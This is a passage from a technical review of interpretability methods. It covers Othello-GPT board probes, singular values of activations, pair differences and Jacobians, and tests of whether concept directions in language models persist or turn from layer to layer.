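The four colour columns come from Li and colleagues and start after the first layer. The mine/yours column comes from Nanda and colleagues and probably starts there too. They number their points from zero, but their first score cannot come from the embedding, because the embedding contains only the latest move and its position.

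The two groups also split their data differently. Li and colleagues divided individual positions at random, so neighbouring positions from one game could be in both the training and test sets. Nanda and colleagues got their better result on a stricter test, which used 1,000 separate games.

The linear probes failed on disc colour because colour depends on both who owns the disc and whose turn it is. Suppose the network represents "mine" as +1 along some direction and "yours" as −1. A black disc is then at +1 when Black is about to move and at −1 when White is. Over a whole game these values cancel, so black and white discs have nearly the same average. Colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which the nonlinear probes could compute in their hidden layer but the linear ones could not. A linear colour probe trained only on Black's turns should work well on those turns but get nearly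 every disc wrong on White's.

**Random-network baseline.** A probe on the untrained network can reach an error of 27% without any information about which player owns each disc. Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%, and a probe can improve on that by detecting which squares are occupied. As Li and colleagues note, occupancy is a linear function of the moves, since a square is occupied once somebody has played on it. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would have an error of about 23.5%, half of 47%. The linear colour probe on the trained network has an error of 20–23%, which is only slightly better.

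The nonlinear probes are more informative, because extra probe capacity lowers the error by only one to three points on the random network but by up to 20 points on the trained one. The probe therefore did not compute the board state just from information that a random network also preserves.

Nanda and colleagues' untrained control for the new labels is not usable. They report an accuracy of only 34–37% on a random network, below the 53% from always answering "empty", and a properly fitted probe should not do worse than a constant answer. Li and colleagues' earlier experiment provides some of the missing evidence. If a random network had made "mine" and "yours" linearly readable, their nonlinear probe could have combined these labels with whose turn it was to get the colours, as it did in the trained network. The probe failed on the random network, so training is very probably responsible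 for most of the ownership direction.

**What the input contains.** The same network has one concept of each kind. "Empty" depends only on which squares appear in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the direction for "empty" with what the first layer's attention heads write when they copy a move to a later position. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, so "empty" is close to the reverse of "played". A probe for "empty" alone scored 76.8% before the first attention step and 98.9% after it. This 22-point rise over half a layer comes only from collecting moves that were already linear in the full input.

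Ownership is harder to determine because each capture reverses a disc's owner, and whether a move captures a disc depends on the other discs in the line. The network therefore has to combine many moves nonlinearly. Without captures, each disc would still belong to the player who placed it, and counting how many turns ago it was placed would identify that player. Some of the network's heads do something similar, because they attend only to every other move. The network also represents the captures themselves. A linear probe for which discs have just changed sides improved from an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 75 to 97.

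Nanda and colleagues' main comparison uses four baselines. The strongest one it lacks is a linear probe on the complete move list, with each move numbered back from the current turn. This probe would probably do well early in the game, before many captures, and then get worse. Until someone subtracts its score from that of the probe on the network's activations, we can say that the network creates much of the ownership direction, but not exactly how much.

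To test whether the network uses the board, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer to change the owner of one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear edit left 0.12. Erasing a disc with the "empty" direction reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. These results support the new labels more strongly than the probe scores do, because if the labels had been chosen only to suit a linear probe, we would not expect the directions to control the network's moves.

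The network seems to use some shortcut alongside the board late in the game. If it always worked out the board before the legal moves, the complete board should become readable in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order was sometimes reversed from about the thirtieth move onwards, and more often as the game went on. They suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network still seems to use the board there.

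## What the singular values of activations can and cannot show

Singular values measure how prominent a concept is, whereas probe scores do not, because a probe can work perfectly along a direction with little variance. Singular values can therefore help distinguish a direction that the network amplifies from one that it merely keeps. But researchers in this debate compute singular values of three different matrices, and a large first singular value means something different in each.

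### Activations, pair differences and Jacobians

To get the singular values of activations, one runs many inputs through the network, saves each input's vector at one layer and one token position, and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix. A large first singular value means either that all the activations share a large common component or that they vary mostly along one line. Subtracting the average row before computing the singular values removes the common component.

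The spectrum of pair differences consists of the singular values of the difference matrix. A large first singular value means that the pairs differ mostly along one line, though not necessarily in the same direction along it.

The singular values of a layer's Jacobian can be computed at a single input, without contrast pairs. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the right singular vectors as the directions the layer reads and the left ones as the directions it writes. A large first singular value means that the layer strongly stretches a small change along one reading direction, whether or not real inputs ever differ in that direction.

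The three can differ completely. Suppose an activation has four coordinates: the concept (±1), the topic (±3), a constant 10, and one that is always zero. There are four inputs, one for each combination of concept and topic, and they are paired so that both inputs in a pair have the same topic. The next layer multiplies the always-zero coordinate by 5 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Matrix | Singular values | Leading direction |
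|---|---|---|
| Activations, not centred | 20, 6, 2, 0 | The constant |
| Activations, centred | 6, 2, 0, 0 | The topic |
| Pair differences | 2.8, 0, 0, 0 | The concept |
| Jacobian of the next layer | 5, 1, 1, 1 | The unused coordinate |

Only the pair differences point to the concept, because the pairs hold everything else fixed.

Singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, so they can match several concept directions only if those directions are nearly at right angles too, as *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* notes for attention weights. If activations vary equally and independently along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the leading singular vector lies halfway between these directions, about 18 degrees from each, and the second is about 72 degrees from each.

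### The experiments on Spectral Principal Paths

In the first version of their paper, Tian and colleagues studied Idefics2-8B, a vision-language model, using COCO, a collection of more than 330,000 captioned photographs. They report that the cosine similarity between a layer's activation and the layer's leading singular vector was above 0.875. The singular values of the layers' Jacobians grew with depth, and only a few were large at any depth. The cosine similarity between the concept directions of adjacent layers also rose with depth, to about 0.95 in the final layers.

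The cosine of 0.875 is between the singular vector and the whole activation, not the concept direction. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) with the concept and (10, −1) without it. The leading singular vector of the uncentred activations is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.995 with each activation but is orthogonal to the concept direction, (0, 1). With a cosine of 0.875, 23% of the activation's squared length lies outside the singular vector's direction, and a concept could easily fit there.

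Tian and colleagues conclude from this result that the "spectral similarity" between layers approaches 1 along a few paths. But they define spectral similarity as a comparison of one layer's output directions with the next layer's input directions, and an activation that resembles its own layer's singular vector gives no information about the next layer's input directions. They also remark that the leading singular vector of the attention matrix aligns with the concept direction. The attention matrix has one row and one column per token, so its singular vectors have one entry per token, whereas a concept direction has one entry per coordinate. The paper does not explain how to compare the two.

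Tian and colleagues also projected the activations onto concept directions at every layer and token. Honesty and fairness followed stable patterns when the model was prompted for them, power appeared mainly in later layers, and fearlessness changed in early ones. They say their framework explains these patterns well. But the pattern for power doesn't favour their explanation, because we would also expect a concept to appear mainly in later layers if the network had created it.

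The revision measures the difference matrix directly, in four language models with 80 samples per concept.

| Measurement | Result | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral gap | 1.59–1.83 | The leading direction has 2.5–3.3 times the squared size of the second |
| Spectral gap with a shared prefix | 1.29–1.36 | 1.7–1.8 times |
| Cosine between adjacent layers' directions | 0.785–0.881 | A turn of 28–38 degrees per layer |
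| Interference ratio | 2.7–2.9 | 12–14% of the fluctuation energy lies in one direction |

These gaps are modest for a theory that requires the first singular value to be much larger than the second. They also don't determine the leading direction's share of the total squared difference. With 80 pairs and a gap of 1.83, that share could be anywhere from 4%, if the other 79 singular values are all equal, to 77%, if only two singular values are above zero. The drop with a shared prefix suggests that the gap depends partly on the text around the concept.

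The measured turns are also large, five to seven times the 5.7 degrees per layer that Tian and colleagues use to illustrate their theory in an appendix. Turns of 5.7 degrees would add up to about 32 degrees over 32 layers if they were independent. For the average Jacobian alone to turn a direction by 28 degrees, its update would have to be at least 47% as long as the vector it acts on. But at the measured gaps, the lemma that ensures the leading direction stays the leading one allows average updates of only 23–29% of that length. Either the updates are larger than the lemma allows, or much of the turning comes from individual pairs' changes differing from the average.

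The interference ratio concerns these departures. It divides their overall size by their size along the one direction where they are largest:

$$\text{interference ratio} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \lVert f_k \rVert^2}}{\sigma_1(F)}$$

Here $f_k$ is the departure of pair $k$, and $F$ is the matrix with these departures as rows. If all the departures lie along one line, the ratio is 1. The fluctuation energy is the sum of the departures' squared lengths, and the share of it along the worst direction is 1 divided by the square of the ratio. For ratios of 2.7 to 2.9, that share is about 14% to 12%.

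A fair test of whether the departures are incoherent compares them with 80 random vectors, because 80 vectors cannot spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. For random vectors, the ratio would be about 7.8, and the direction with the most energy would hold 1.6% of the total. The real departures have seven to eight times that share in one direction, so they scatter much less than random vectors, though they are far from lying along one line.

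If the departures are as long as the concept difference, their effect along the worst direction is about 35% of the signal, instead of the 13% expected from random scatter. The theorem's bound then multiplies this by 2.2 to 2.7, because the spectral gap is small. Even with no other source of error, the theorem would allow the direction to turn by 50 to 87 degrees at each layer. With departures half as long, it would allow 22 to 30 degrees. We cannot tell from the ratio alone which case applies, because it does not include the size of the concept signal.

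### Persistence is not origin

Both sets of experiments test whether a direction persists from one layer to the next. Like the stability theorem, they cannot show whether the direction came from the input or formed in an earlier block. Testing that would require the difference matrix at layer zero, and Tian and colleagues give no separate result for that layer.

They also do not say whether the last token differs within a pair, although the theory tracks the last token. If both texts end in the same token, as in the full stop example, layer zero has no leading direction. If the texts always end in "honest" and "dishonest", the spectral gap at layer zero is infinite, as with the fixed instructions, and is not evidence about honesty in general.

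A useful test would vary the final words, using pairs that end in "honest" and "dishonest", "sincere" and "insincere", or "truthful" and "deceitful". The gap at layer zero would then show whether the embedding table uses one direction for all of these contrasts. If it did, and later layers kept that direction, the result would support the input-embedding version of the hypothesis but not the raw-input version.

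### How labels align with the top singular vectors

An earlier paper, *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (Imani, Hu and White, 2021), measured how strongly labels align with the high-variance directions of the input as well as those of untrained and trained layers.

They gave each example a label of +1 or −1 and listed the labels in a vector $y$. The left singular vectors $u_i$ of an activation matrix also have one entry per example, so one can compare them with $y$. For a threshold $\tau$, the alignment is

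$$\text{Alignment}(\tau) = \sum_{i:\,\sigma_i \ge \tau} (u_i \cdot y)^2$$

Alignment is the squared length of the part of the label vector that lies along singular vectors with a singular value of at least $\tau$. In the earlier example with a concept (±1) and lighting (±3), four inputs give singular values of 2 for the concept and 6 for the lighting, so the alignment is 0 at a threshold of 3. The layer that triples the concept and divides the lighting by three swaps the singular values and raises the alignment to its maximum of 4, even though a probe could already detect the concept perfectly before that layer. Imani and colleagues scale the representations so that no vector is longer than 1, which prevents a layer from scoring higher just because its activations are larger.

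For the first two classes of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the labels aligned well with the top singular vectors of the raw pixels. When Imani and colleagues shuffled the labels, the alignment spread almost evenly over all the singular vectors. The difference between the two classes was therefore prominent in the input before any network processed it.

They then trained networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and on a regression task with CT scans. Before training, alignment fell from each layer to the next, and they suggest that random layers probably lose some of the input's information. After training, alignment rose from each layer to the next, so training, rather than depth alone, amplified the labels in these networks.

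Alignment also rose in networks with only linear activations, which cannot make classes more separable. Training can therefore amplify a concept without making it more linear. Conversely, a fixed nonlinear expansion of the pixels made pairs of classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, perfectly separable by a linear model but left their alignment low. Features from a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet were much better aligned than the pixels, while features from the same network with random weights were extremely poorly aligned.

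High alignment is useful because gradient descent with a small step size reduces error faster along directions with larger singular values. For a linear model trained on the activations, each step multiplies the remaining error along singular vector $i$ by $1 - \eta\sigma_i^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, ten steps leave about 1% of the error along a direction with a singular value of 6, but 90% along one with a singular value of 1.

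These results support amplification for concepts that a network is trained to predict. Two further experiments show why we should not extend this conclusion to all concepts.

Imani and colleagues trained a network on shuffled MNIST labels. The final hidden layer came to align strongly with the shuffled labels of the training images, even though the input had no such alignment. A network may therefore have created the direction behind strong alignment in a late layer, and we can tell whether it did only by comparing that alignment with the input's.

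The other used artificial tasks with six variables, such as "if A is above 0.5, return B, otherwise return C". Training on one task raised the alignment of another task that used the same variables in a different order. But it lowered the alignment of a task that used the other three variables to below its level in the original input. A network may therefore make a concept less prominent if the concept isn't needed for the training task. We do not know in advance which case applies to honesty or fairness in a language model.

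The measure also does not depend on orientation. If a layer swaps two coordinates, the left singular vectors and the singular values stay the same, so the alignment does too. Rising alignment therefore shows that a concept has become more prominent, but not that its direction has stayed the same.

A direction with high variance in a layer's activations may have little effect on the network's prediction. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, therefore take the singular vectors of a layer's activations and re-rank them by how sensitive the network's output is to each. Even a highly ranked vector may not correspond to one concept. In Inception v3, the vector for "police van" responded both to vehicle parts and to dogs' paws, and Graziani and colleagues had to cluster the images to separate the two.

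### Large singular values without the concept

A single coordinate with very large values can be mistaken for a concept direction. Suppose a concept adds the same unit vector to the difference within each of 80 pairs, while an unrelated coordinate differs by +3 in half of the pairs and by −3 in the other half. The singular values are 26.8 for the unrelated coordinate and 8.9 for the concept, a spectral gap of 3. The residual stream can carry the coordinate from block to block, so the cosine between adjacent layers may also be close to 1. By both measures, this unrelated direction looks better than those in the four language models.

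The average difference reveals the problem, because the +3s and −3s cancel and only the concept remains. The cosine between the leading direction and the average difference, which is zero in this example, is therefore worth reporting. Repeating the analysis without the largest coordinates also helps. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance is riskier, because it changes the angles between directions.

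Token position can have a similar effect. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) decomposes one linear map per prompt token in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. The first token's map had the largest singular values. A spectrum that mixes several positions could therefore reflect token position, so it is better to analyse one position at a time.

Centring removes a shared mean from the activations. This is unnecessary for pair differences, because subtracting one member of a pair from the other already cancels anything they share. Centring the difference matrix can also remove the concept itself. For example, if every pair differs by exactly (2, 0), subtracting the average row leaves only zeros.

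Growing activations make raw singular values hard to compare between layers. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* reports that in most trained language models, token vectors grow roughly exponentially with depth. If every block lengthens all vectors by 10%, the singular values of the activations are 21 times as large after 32 blocks, even though no direction has gained on any other. The concept's share of the total variance avoids this problem:

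$$\text{share} = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{4\,V}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the class means, $V$ is the total variance summed over all coordinates, and the two classes have the same number of examples. In the lighting example, this share rose from 10% to 90%. Multiplying all activations by the same number does not change the share, and it is the most direct measurement for the amplified verdict. A few very large coordinates can dominate the total variance, so the share also needs to be computed without them.

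Small samples create a less obvious bias. Suppose the concept again adds a difference of length 1 to every pair, but each pair also has an unrelated difference of length 10 in a random direction. Averaging 80 pairs reduces this noise only to a length of about 1.1, so noise makes up more than half of the squared length of the estimated direction. If the next block changes nothing, the two layers' estimates from the same 80 pairs have a cosine of exactly 1, but most of that agreement comes from the noise they share.

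One remedy is to estimate the direction at one layer from half of the pairs and at the next layer from the other half. In this example, the cosine between the two estimates drops to about 0.29. It is just as low when both estimates come from the same layer, so the drop does not show that the direction has turned. The cosine between layers should therefore be compared with the split-half cosine within a layer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* uses a split-half check for its own spectrum, with about 19,000 token positions instead of 80 pairs.

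Shuffling labels is another standard control, but shuffling them within pairs cannot test the spectral gap of the difference matrix. Swapping the two members of a pair reverses the sign of one row, which leaves the singular values, and therefore the spectral gap, unchanged. The average difference does change. If every pair differs by the same vector of length 1, randomly assigning the labels within each of 80 pairs typically reduces the length of the average to about 0.11.

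Testing the gap requires new pairs of texts that do not differ in the concept. For example, both texts could be honest but differ in topic and length about as much as the original pairs do. If these pairs also had a gap of 1.6, the original gap would not be evidence of an honesty direction.

An untrained network may be the most important control for the cosines between layers. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for OLMo 3 7B before and after training. In the untrained model, the Jacobians of all blocks after the first were nearly symmetric, with eigenvalues close to 1, so each block passed small changes in its input through almost unchanged. Directions in such a network should be stable across layers, perhaps more stable than those in the trained models of Tian and colleagues, so high cosines between adjacent layers could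 come from the residual connection alone.

### Jacobians across successive blocks

The power iteration argument of the Spectral Principal Path requires each block to write its strongest signal in the directions that the next block reads most strongly. Fernando and Guitchounts tested this in OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B with 1,000 text samples. They measured how much the 64 strongest writing directions of each block overlapped with the 64 strongest reading directions of the next. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. It was at or near 0.016 in all three models.

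This is direct evidence against the spectral similarity near 1 that Tian and colleagues infer. But the product of the blocks' Jacobians still concentrates small changes in a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise this with the effective rank, which counts directions according to their share of the squared singular values. In Llama, it fell from about 436 for the last block alone to 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it. Training therefore produces a few dominant directions, as the theory predicts, even though neighbouring blocks do not match as the theory assumes.

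A matrix with a low effective rank can still transmit directions other than the dominant ones. For example, a matrix that multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves another unchanged has an effective rank of only 1.06, but transmits both. Fernando and Guitchounts also passed each token through a block separately, so their Jacobians, like the recursion of Tian and colleagues, leave out what attention brings in from other tokens.

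Other experiments showed strong coupling between blocks. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* examines more than 30 language models, using full prompts and removing the residual connection from each Jacobian. In trained models, the top singular vectors of one block nearly diagonalised the Jacobians of other blocks. Untrained models showed no coupling between different depths. In two Pythia models, the coupling grew throughout training and became strongest between adjacent blocks. Across models, coupling explained about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, although better models may differ in many other ways.

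The main coupling measure compares the blocks' reading directions with each other and their writing directions with each other. Blocks can therefore score perfectly even if none of them reads what the previous one wrote. Suppose every block reads the component along (1, 0) and adds that amount along (0, 1). The blocks are perfectly coupled, but each writes at right angles to what the next one reads. With the residual connection, an input difference of (1, 0) becomes (1, 10) after ten blocks, which lies almost entirely along (0, 1). Strong coupling can thus occur when blocks re-encode a difference in a new direction as well as when they amplify it.

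This distinction may not fully reconcile the two sets of results. Fernando and Guitchounts found that reading and writing directions largely overlap within each of Llama's late blocks. If each block's writing directions also matched those of the next block, as the coupling results suggest, we would expect these late blocks to score well above 0.016. The most obvious differences between the methods are the residual connection and the missing context. Running both measurements on the same Jacobians would show which difference matters.

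Alignment can also arise from matrix multiplication. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) proves that if a matrix $A$ has widely separated singular values, then the top writing directions of the product $AB$ stay close to those of $A$ for a wide class of matrices $B$. For example, let $A$ multiply the first coordinate by 100 and leave the second unchanged, and let $B$ send $(x, y)$ to $(x, x+y)$. The top writing direction of $B$ is 58 degrees from the first axis, but the top writing direction of $AB$ is only 0.6 degrees from it. So if part of a network writes to the same directions as the whole network, that is not evidence that training coordinated their layers, and it does not show that the signal started in those directions.

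Theory gives a reason to expect real coordination in classifiers. *Residual Alignment* (2024) analyses a simplified problem in which one can choose the Jacobians of a residual network freely, with a penalty on their size. In the best solution, all singular vectors are aligned, and every block stretches a single direction by the same amount. Equal stretching is efficient because the gains multiply. Adding 50% to a direction in each of two blocks multiplies the signal by 2.25, while adding 100% in one block only doubles it. This is an argument for steady amplification of the direction that the classifier needs. It does not cover concepts outside the training task, and one cannot freely choose the Jacobians of a real network.

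The early blocks fit least well with the idea that layers simply preserve a direction. In Llama's first five blocks, the overlap between the reading and writing directions of the same block was only about 0.04, close to chance, compared with 0.70 in block 29. The learned part of the Jacobian was 96% as large as the whole Jacobian at the start and 52% near the end. OLMo's early blocks overlapped much more, at 0.43, so the pattern varies between models. In Llama, at least, the small updates that the stability theorem requires are least plausible in the first few blocks, where the network either keeps the direction from the embeddings or replaces it.

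## Following one direction from layer to layer

A concept direction at layer 25 can match the direction at layer 5 in three senses. The two vectors can point the same way, a probe trained at layer 5 can still work at layer 25, or the blocks in between can turn the first vector into the second. Each sense has its own test, and a pair of directions can pass one and fail another.

### Cosine, probe transfer and the Jacobian

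Suppose a concept shifts the activations by (1, 0) at layer 5. Later blocks leave this shift in place and add a shift of (0, 3), so the concept direction at layer 25 is (1, 3).

The cosine between the two directions is 0.32, so they are about 72 degrees apart. The early probe reads only the first coordinate, which still differs by 1, so it works as well as before unless later blocks have added something else to that coordinate. The third test multiplies the early direction by each block's Jacobian in turn and compares the result with the direction measured at layer 25. If the blocks computed the new shift from the first coordinate, the result is (1, 3), which matches the late direction exactly. If attention brought the new shift in from other tokens, this token's own Jacobians leave (1, 0) unchanged, and the cosine with the late direction stays at 0.32.

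| Test | What success supports | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the early and late directions | Inherited, or amplified if the share of variance has grown | Re-encoded, created, or an old signal next to a larger new one |
| Early probe on late activations | The early signal is still readable along the old axis | Re-encoded, created, or other content now interferes |
| Early direction carried forward by Jacobians | Inherited if the direction has not turned, re-encoded if it has | Created, brought in from other tokens, or too large a change for a linear approximation |

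A fixed threshold can make probe transfer look worse than it is. If the blocks add the same constant to every activation, all the scores shift and the old threshold fails, even though the classes are still as far apart. The shift doesn't change AUROC or correlation, so they are better measures of transfer.

Only the Jacobian test can identify re-encoding, but it can mislead when the early direction depends on context. In exclusive-or, the early direction is (1, 0) when $x_2 = 0$ and (−1, 0) when $x_2 = 1$. The units $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ map these directions to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each passes the test in its own context even though the layer has created the concept direction. A concept direction should therefore count as re-encoded only if the early direction already works across contexts.

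### Why neighbouring layers settle little

The residual connection alone can make the directions at neighbouring layers similar. If a block adds to the class difference a vector half as long and at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new class differences is still 0.89.

Small turns can add up over many layers. A cosine of 0.853, within the range that Tian and colleagues report for adjacent layers, means a turn of 31 degrees. A network with 28 layers has 27 such steps. If each turn goes in a new random direction, independent of the starting direction and of all earlier turns, each step multiplies the expected cosine with the starting direction by 0.853:

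$$0.853^{27} \approx 0.014$$

Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so no detectable similarity would remain.

The result depends on the independence assumption. If all 27 turns went the same way in one plane, they would add up to 849 degrees and the end-to-end cosine would be −0.63. If each layer's direction instead combined one shared vector with a part unique to that layer, the cosine could be 0.853 between any two layers, including the first and the last. The same adjacent cosines are compatible with an end-to-end cosine of −0.63, 0.01 or 0.85. It is better to measure the end-to-end cosine directly, which needs no new data, and compare it with the split-half cosines at both layers.

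Comparing all pairs of layers also shows where a direction changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did this for probes that predict a model's preferences. The probe directions formed two groups, one in layers 2 to 17 and one in layers 29 to 59. Within the late group, cosines were at least 0.8 between adjacent layers and at least 0.5 between all pairs. But the early directions were close to orthogonal to the late ones, and early probes transferred poorly to late layers. The paper measured transfer by correlation, so a constant shift cannot explain the poor transfer.

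### Geometric Evolution Maps

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports the largest measurement of how concept directions turn from layer to layer. It covers 29 base language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, from families including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Llama and Qwen. The 17 concepts include sentiment, negation, sarcasm, deception and causation, each with about 250 pairs of sentences. At every layer, Henry computed a concept's direction as the difference between class means at the final token.

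The layers fall into regions based on a separation score, the distance between the class means divided by the spread within the classes. Each peak in the score across layers defines a region, and the boundaries lie at the low points between peaks, so the regions cover the whole network. The 493 model-concept pairs had 2.2 regions on average, and 113 had only one.

The average cosine between the directions at a region's first and last layers was 0.285. At that value, only 8% of the squared length of the final direction lies along the initial one. The cosine was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 for 15.4%. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.103 for GPT-2 to 0.489 for Qwen2.5-3B.

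To check for estimation noise, Henry estimated the direction separately from two halves of the pairs at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970. But this check used the layer where the separation peaks, and the direction at the start of a region is likely to be noisier. If the direction did not turn at all, unshared noise would have to make up about 92% of the squared length of the initial estimate to produce a cosine of 0.285. That seems unlikely as an average, though it could happen at an early layer where attention has brought little of the concept to the final token. In Gemma-2-2B, the cosine between the two halves' estimates was only 0.760, so its results are less reliable.

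The average also depends on how the method divides the layers. Wider regions allow more turning, and a region's width correlated at −0.53 with its cosine. But the largest turn between two adjacent layers barely depended on width and averaged about 52 degrees (a cosine of 0.62), so the choice of boundaries does not fully explain the turning.

Henry describes the direction at the end of a region as settled, but it often continues to change. Of the 1,091 regions, 493 end at the last layer, so they have no next layer to compare. For the other 598, the average cosine with the next layer was 0.828, a turn of 34 degrees. The study does not measure whether a settled direction persists to the output. It also starts after the first block, so it omits the change from the embeddings, which matters most for the input-embedding hypothesis. Because it ignores the sign of each cosine, it would count a complete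 reversal as no turn.

The choice of estimator probably matters little for most concepts. Tian and colleagues follow the leading direction of the difference matrix. Henry compared this direction with the difference of means in 102 combinations of model and concept, and the median cosine between the two was 0.99. They differed substantially in a minority of cases, and in those the difference of means classified new sentences better.

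To test whether later directions depend on earlier ones, Henry removed the component along the settled direction just after each earlier region in three models, then measured the separation at the end of the last region. The separation fell in 37 of 42 cases, by an average of 25% in Pythia-6.9B, 15% in GPT-2 XL and 40% in Qwen2.5-7B. The later separation therefore depended partly on the earlier direction, but most of it remained. The concept may also have been present along other directions, or later blocks may have rebuilt it from other information.

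### One concept in different contexts

A direction averaged over many texts may not be the one that matters in a particular text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, looked for the most effective direction in each context, the small change to an activation that best promotes words expressing a concept. They compute it as

$$v^* \propto (G + \lambda I)^{-1} J^\top F r$$

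The vector $r$ marks the words that express the concept, $J$ is the Jacobian from the activation to the model's output scores, and $F$ converts changes in scores into changes in probability. The matrix $G = J^\top F J$ measures how strongly the output responds to each direction, and $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable.

The effective direction depends on how the remaining layers would respond to a change in activations, while the difference of means depends on how activations vary between inputs with and without the concept. For example, a concept might add (1, 0) in two contexts, while the later layers respond only to the first coordinate in one context and only to the second in the other. The difference of means is then (1, 0) in both contexts, but the effective directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

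Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with eight neutral contexts per concept. In early layers, the effective directions for one concept were nearly orthogonal across contexts. Their cosine similarity rose in later layers, where it exceeded the similarity between directions for different concepts, but it stayed below 0.2 in most of the models.

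Two different vectors could still have the same effect, so Shafran and Geva also tested the direction from one context in another. In early layers, its alignment with the concept's words was less than a tenth of that of the second context's own direction. This ratio rose in later layers but stayed at or below 0.4.

We should expect some of this rise whatever the network has learned, because few blocks remain between the activation and the output in late layers, and every context uses the same final matrix to compute the scores. The low similarity in early layers shows that no single vector is the best intervention in every context, but there could still be a consistent difference of means in those layers.

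This dependence can appear even within a single prompt. For "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the difference-of-means direction for green aligned with the concept at 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the last word. Adding the direction at "green" affected the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last word, even though the output was more sensitive to changes at the last word.

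Probes provide separate evidence of context dependence in early layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on simple factual statements. From layer 4 onwards, they were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always gave false statements higher truth scores than true ones. Probes from middle layers worked on both kinds. An exclusive-or would produce this pattern. The early probes may detect whether a city and a country belong together, and later layers then combine this with "not". If so, the direction that works on both kinds of statement is formed inside the network.

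A direction does not always become more consistent in later layers. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), probes that predict a problem's difficulty transferred between languages best in shallow layers. Deeper probes were more accurate within a language but transferred less well. Yang and colleagues prove that greater depth improves abstraction in a simple linear model, but their result does not guarantee that abstraction increases from layer to layer for every concept.

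### Predicting how a change travels

Within one context, much of what happens to a direction is predictable. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, studied three sizes of GPT-2 on ten tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. They added a small multiple of a layer's concept direction to the last token's activation and measured the change in the concept score at the end of the network. They repeated this at every layer to get a curve showing how much the addition at each layer changes the final score.

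They then predicted the curve with a much smaller linear model. For each prompt, they computed every block's Jacobian, which describes how the block responds to small changes, but kept only the concept direction and 31 other dimensions that such a change is likely to reach. The average rank correlation between the predicted and measured curves was about 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large, whose activations have 1,280 dimensions. A direction can therefore turn from layer to layer in a regular way that the Jacobians predict.

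The high correlation concerns the shape of the curve, so it does not show that an early direction ends up parallel to the late one. The added change could also grow along other axes. Supporting re-encoding would require comparing the whole carried vector with the late direction. The evidence for improvement with size also comes from only three models in one family.

The experiment is also easier than tracing a real concept. Nettasinghe and Joseph hold all the other tokens fixed, which is exact for a change at the last token because earlier tokens cannot attend to it. But for a real pair of sentences, this leaves out what attention brings in from the other tokens, and the prediction holds only for small changes.

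The order of averaging matters when a direction is carried forward through several blocks. Suppose two successive blocks both double a signal in one context and both erase it in another. The signal ends up four times as large in the first context and zero in the second, so the average factor is 2. Multiplying the two blocks' average Jacobians gives a factor of 1. Nettasinghe and Joseph therefore compute the whole path for each prompt before averaging.

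### Features carried over, changed and new

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to count features across layers without choosing concepts in advance. They usually train one autoencoder per layer and look for matching features in the next layer, but the counts vary widely depending on the criteria for a match.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) matched features in GPT-2 small by when they are active. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) matched features by direction, using the same autoencoders for GPT-2 small and another set for Gemma-2-2B.

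| Study and model | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Activity correlates at 0.95 or more | More than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and 80% in later layers |
| Cho and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Cosine of at least 0.3 | 86.8% of features have no match after the first step and 16.0% after the second; later steps keep 60–70% |
| Cho and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Cosine of at least 0.3 | 82.8% have no match after the first step and 51.9% after the second; later, under 5% |

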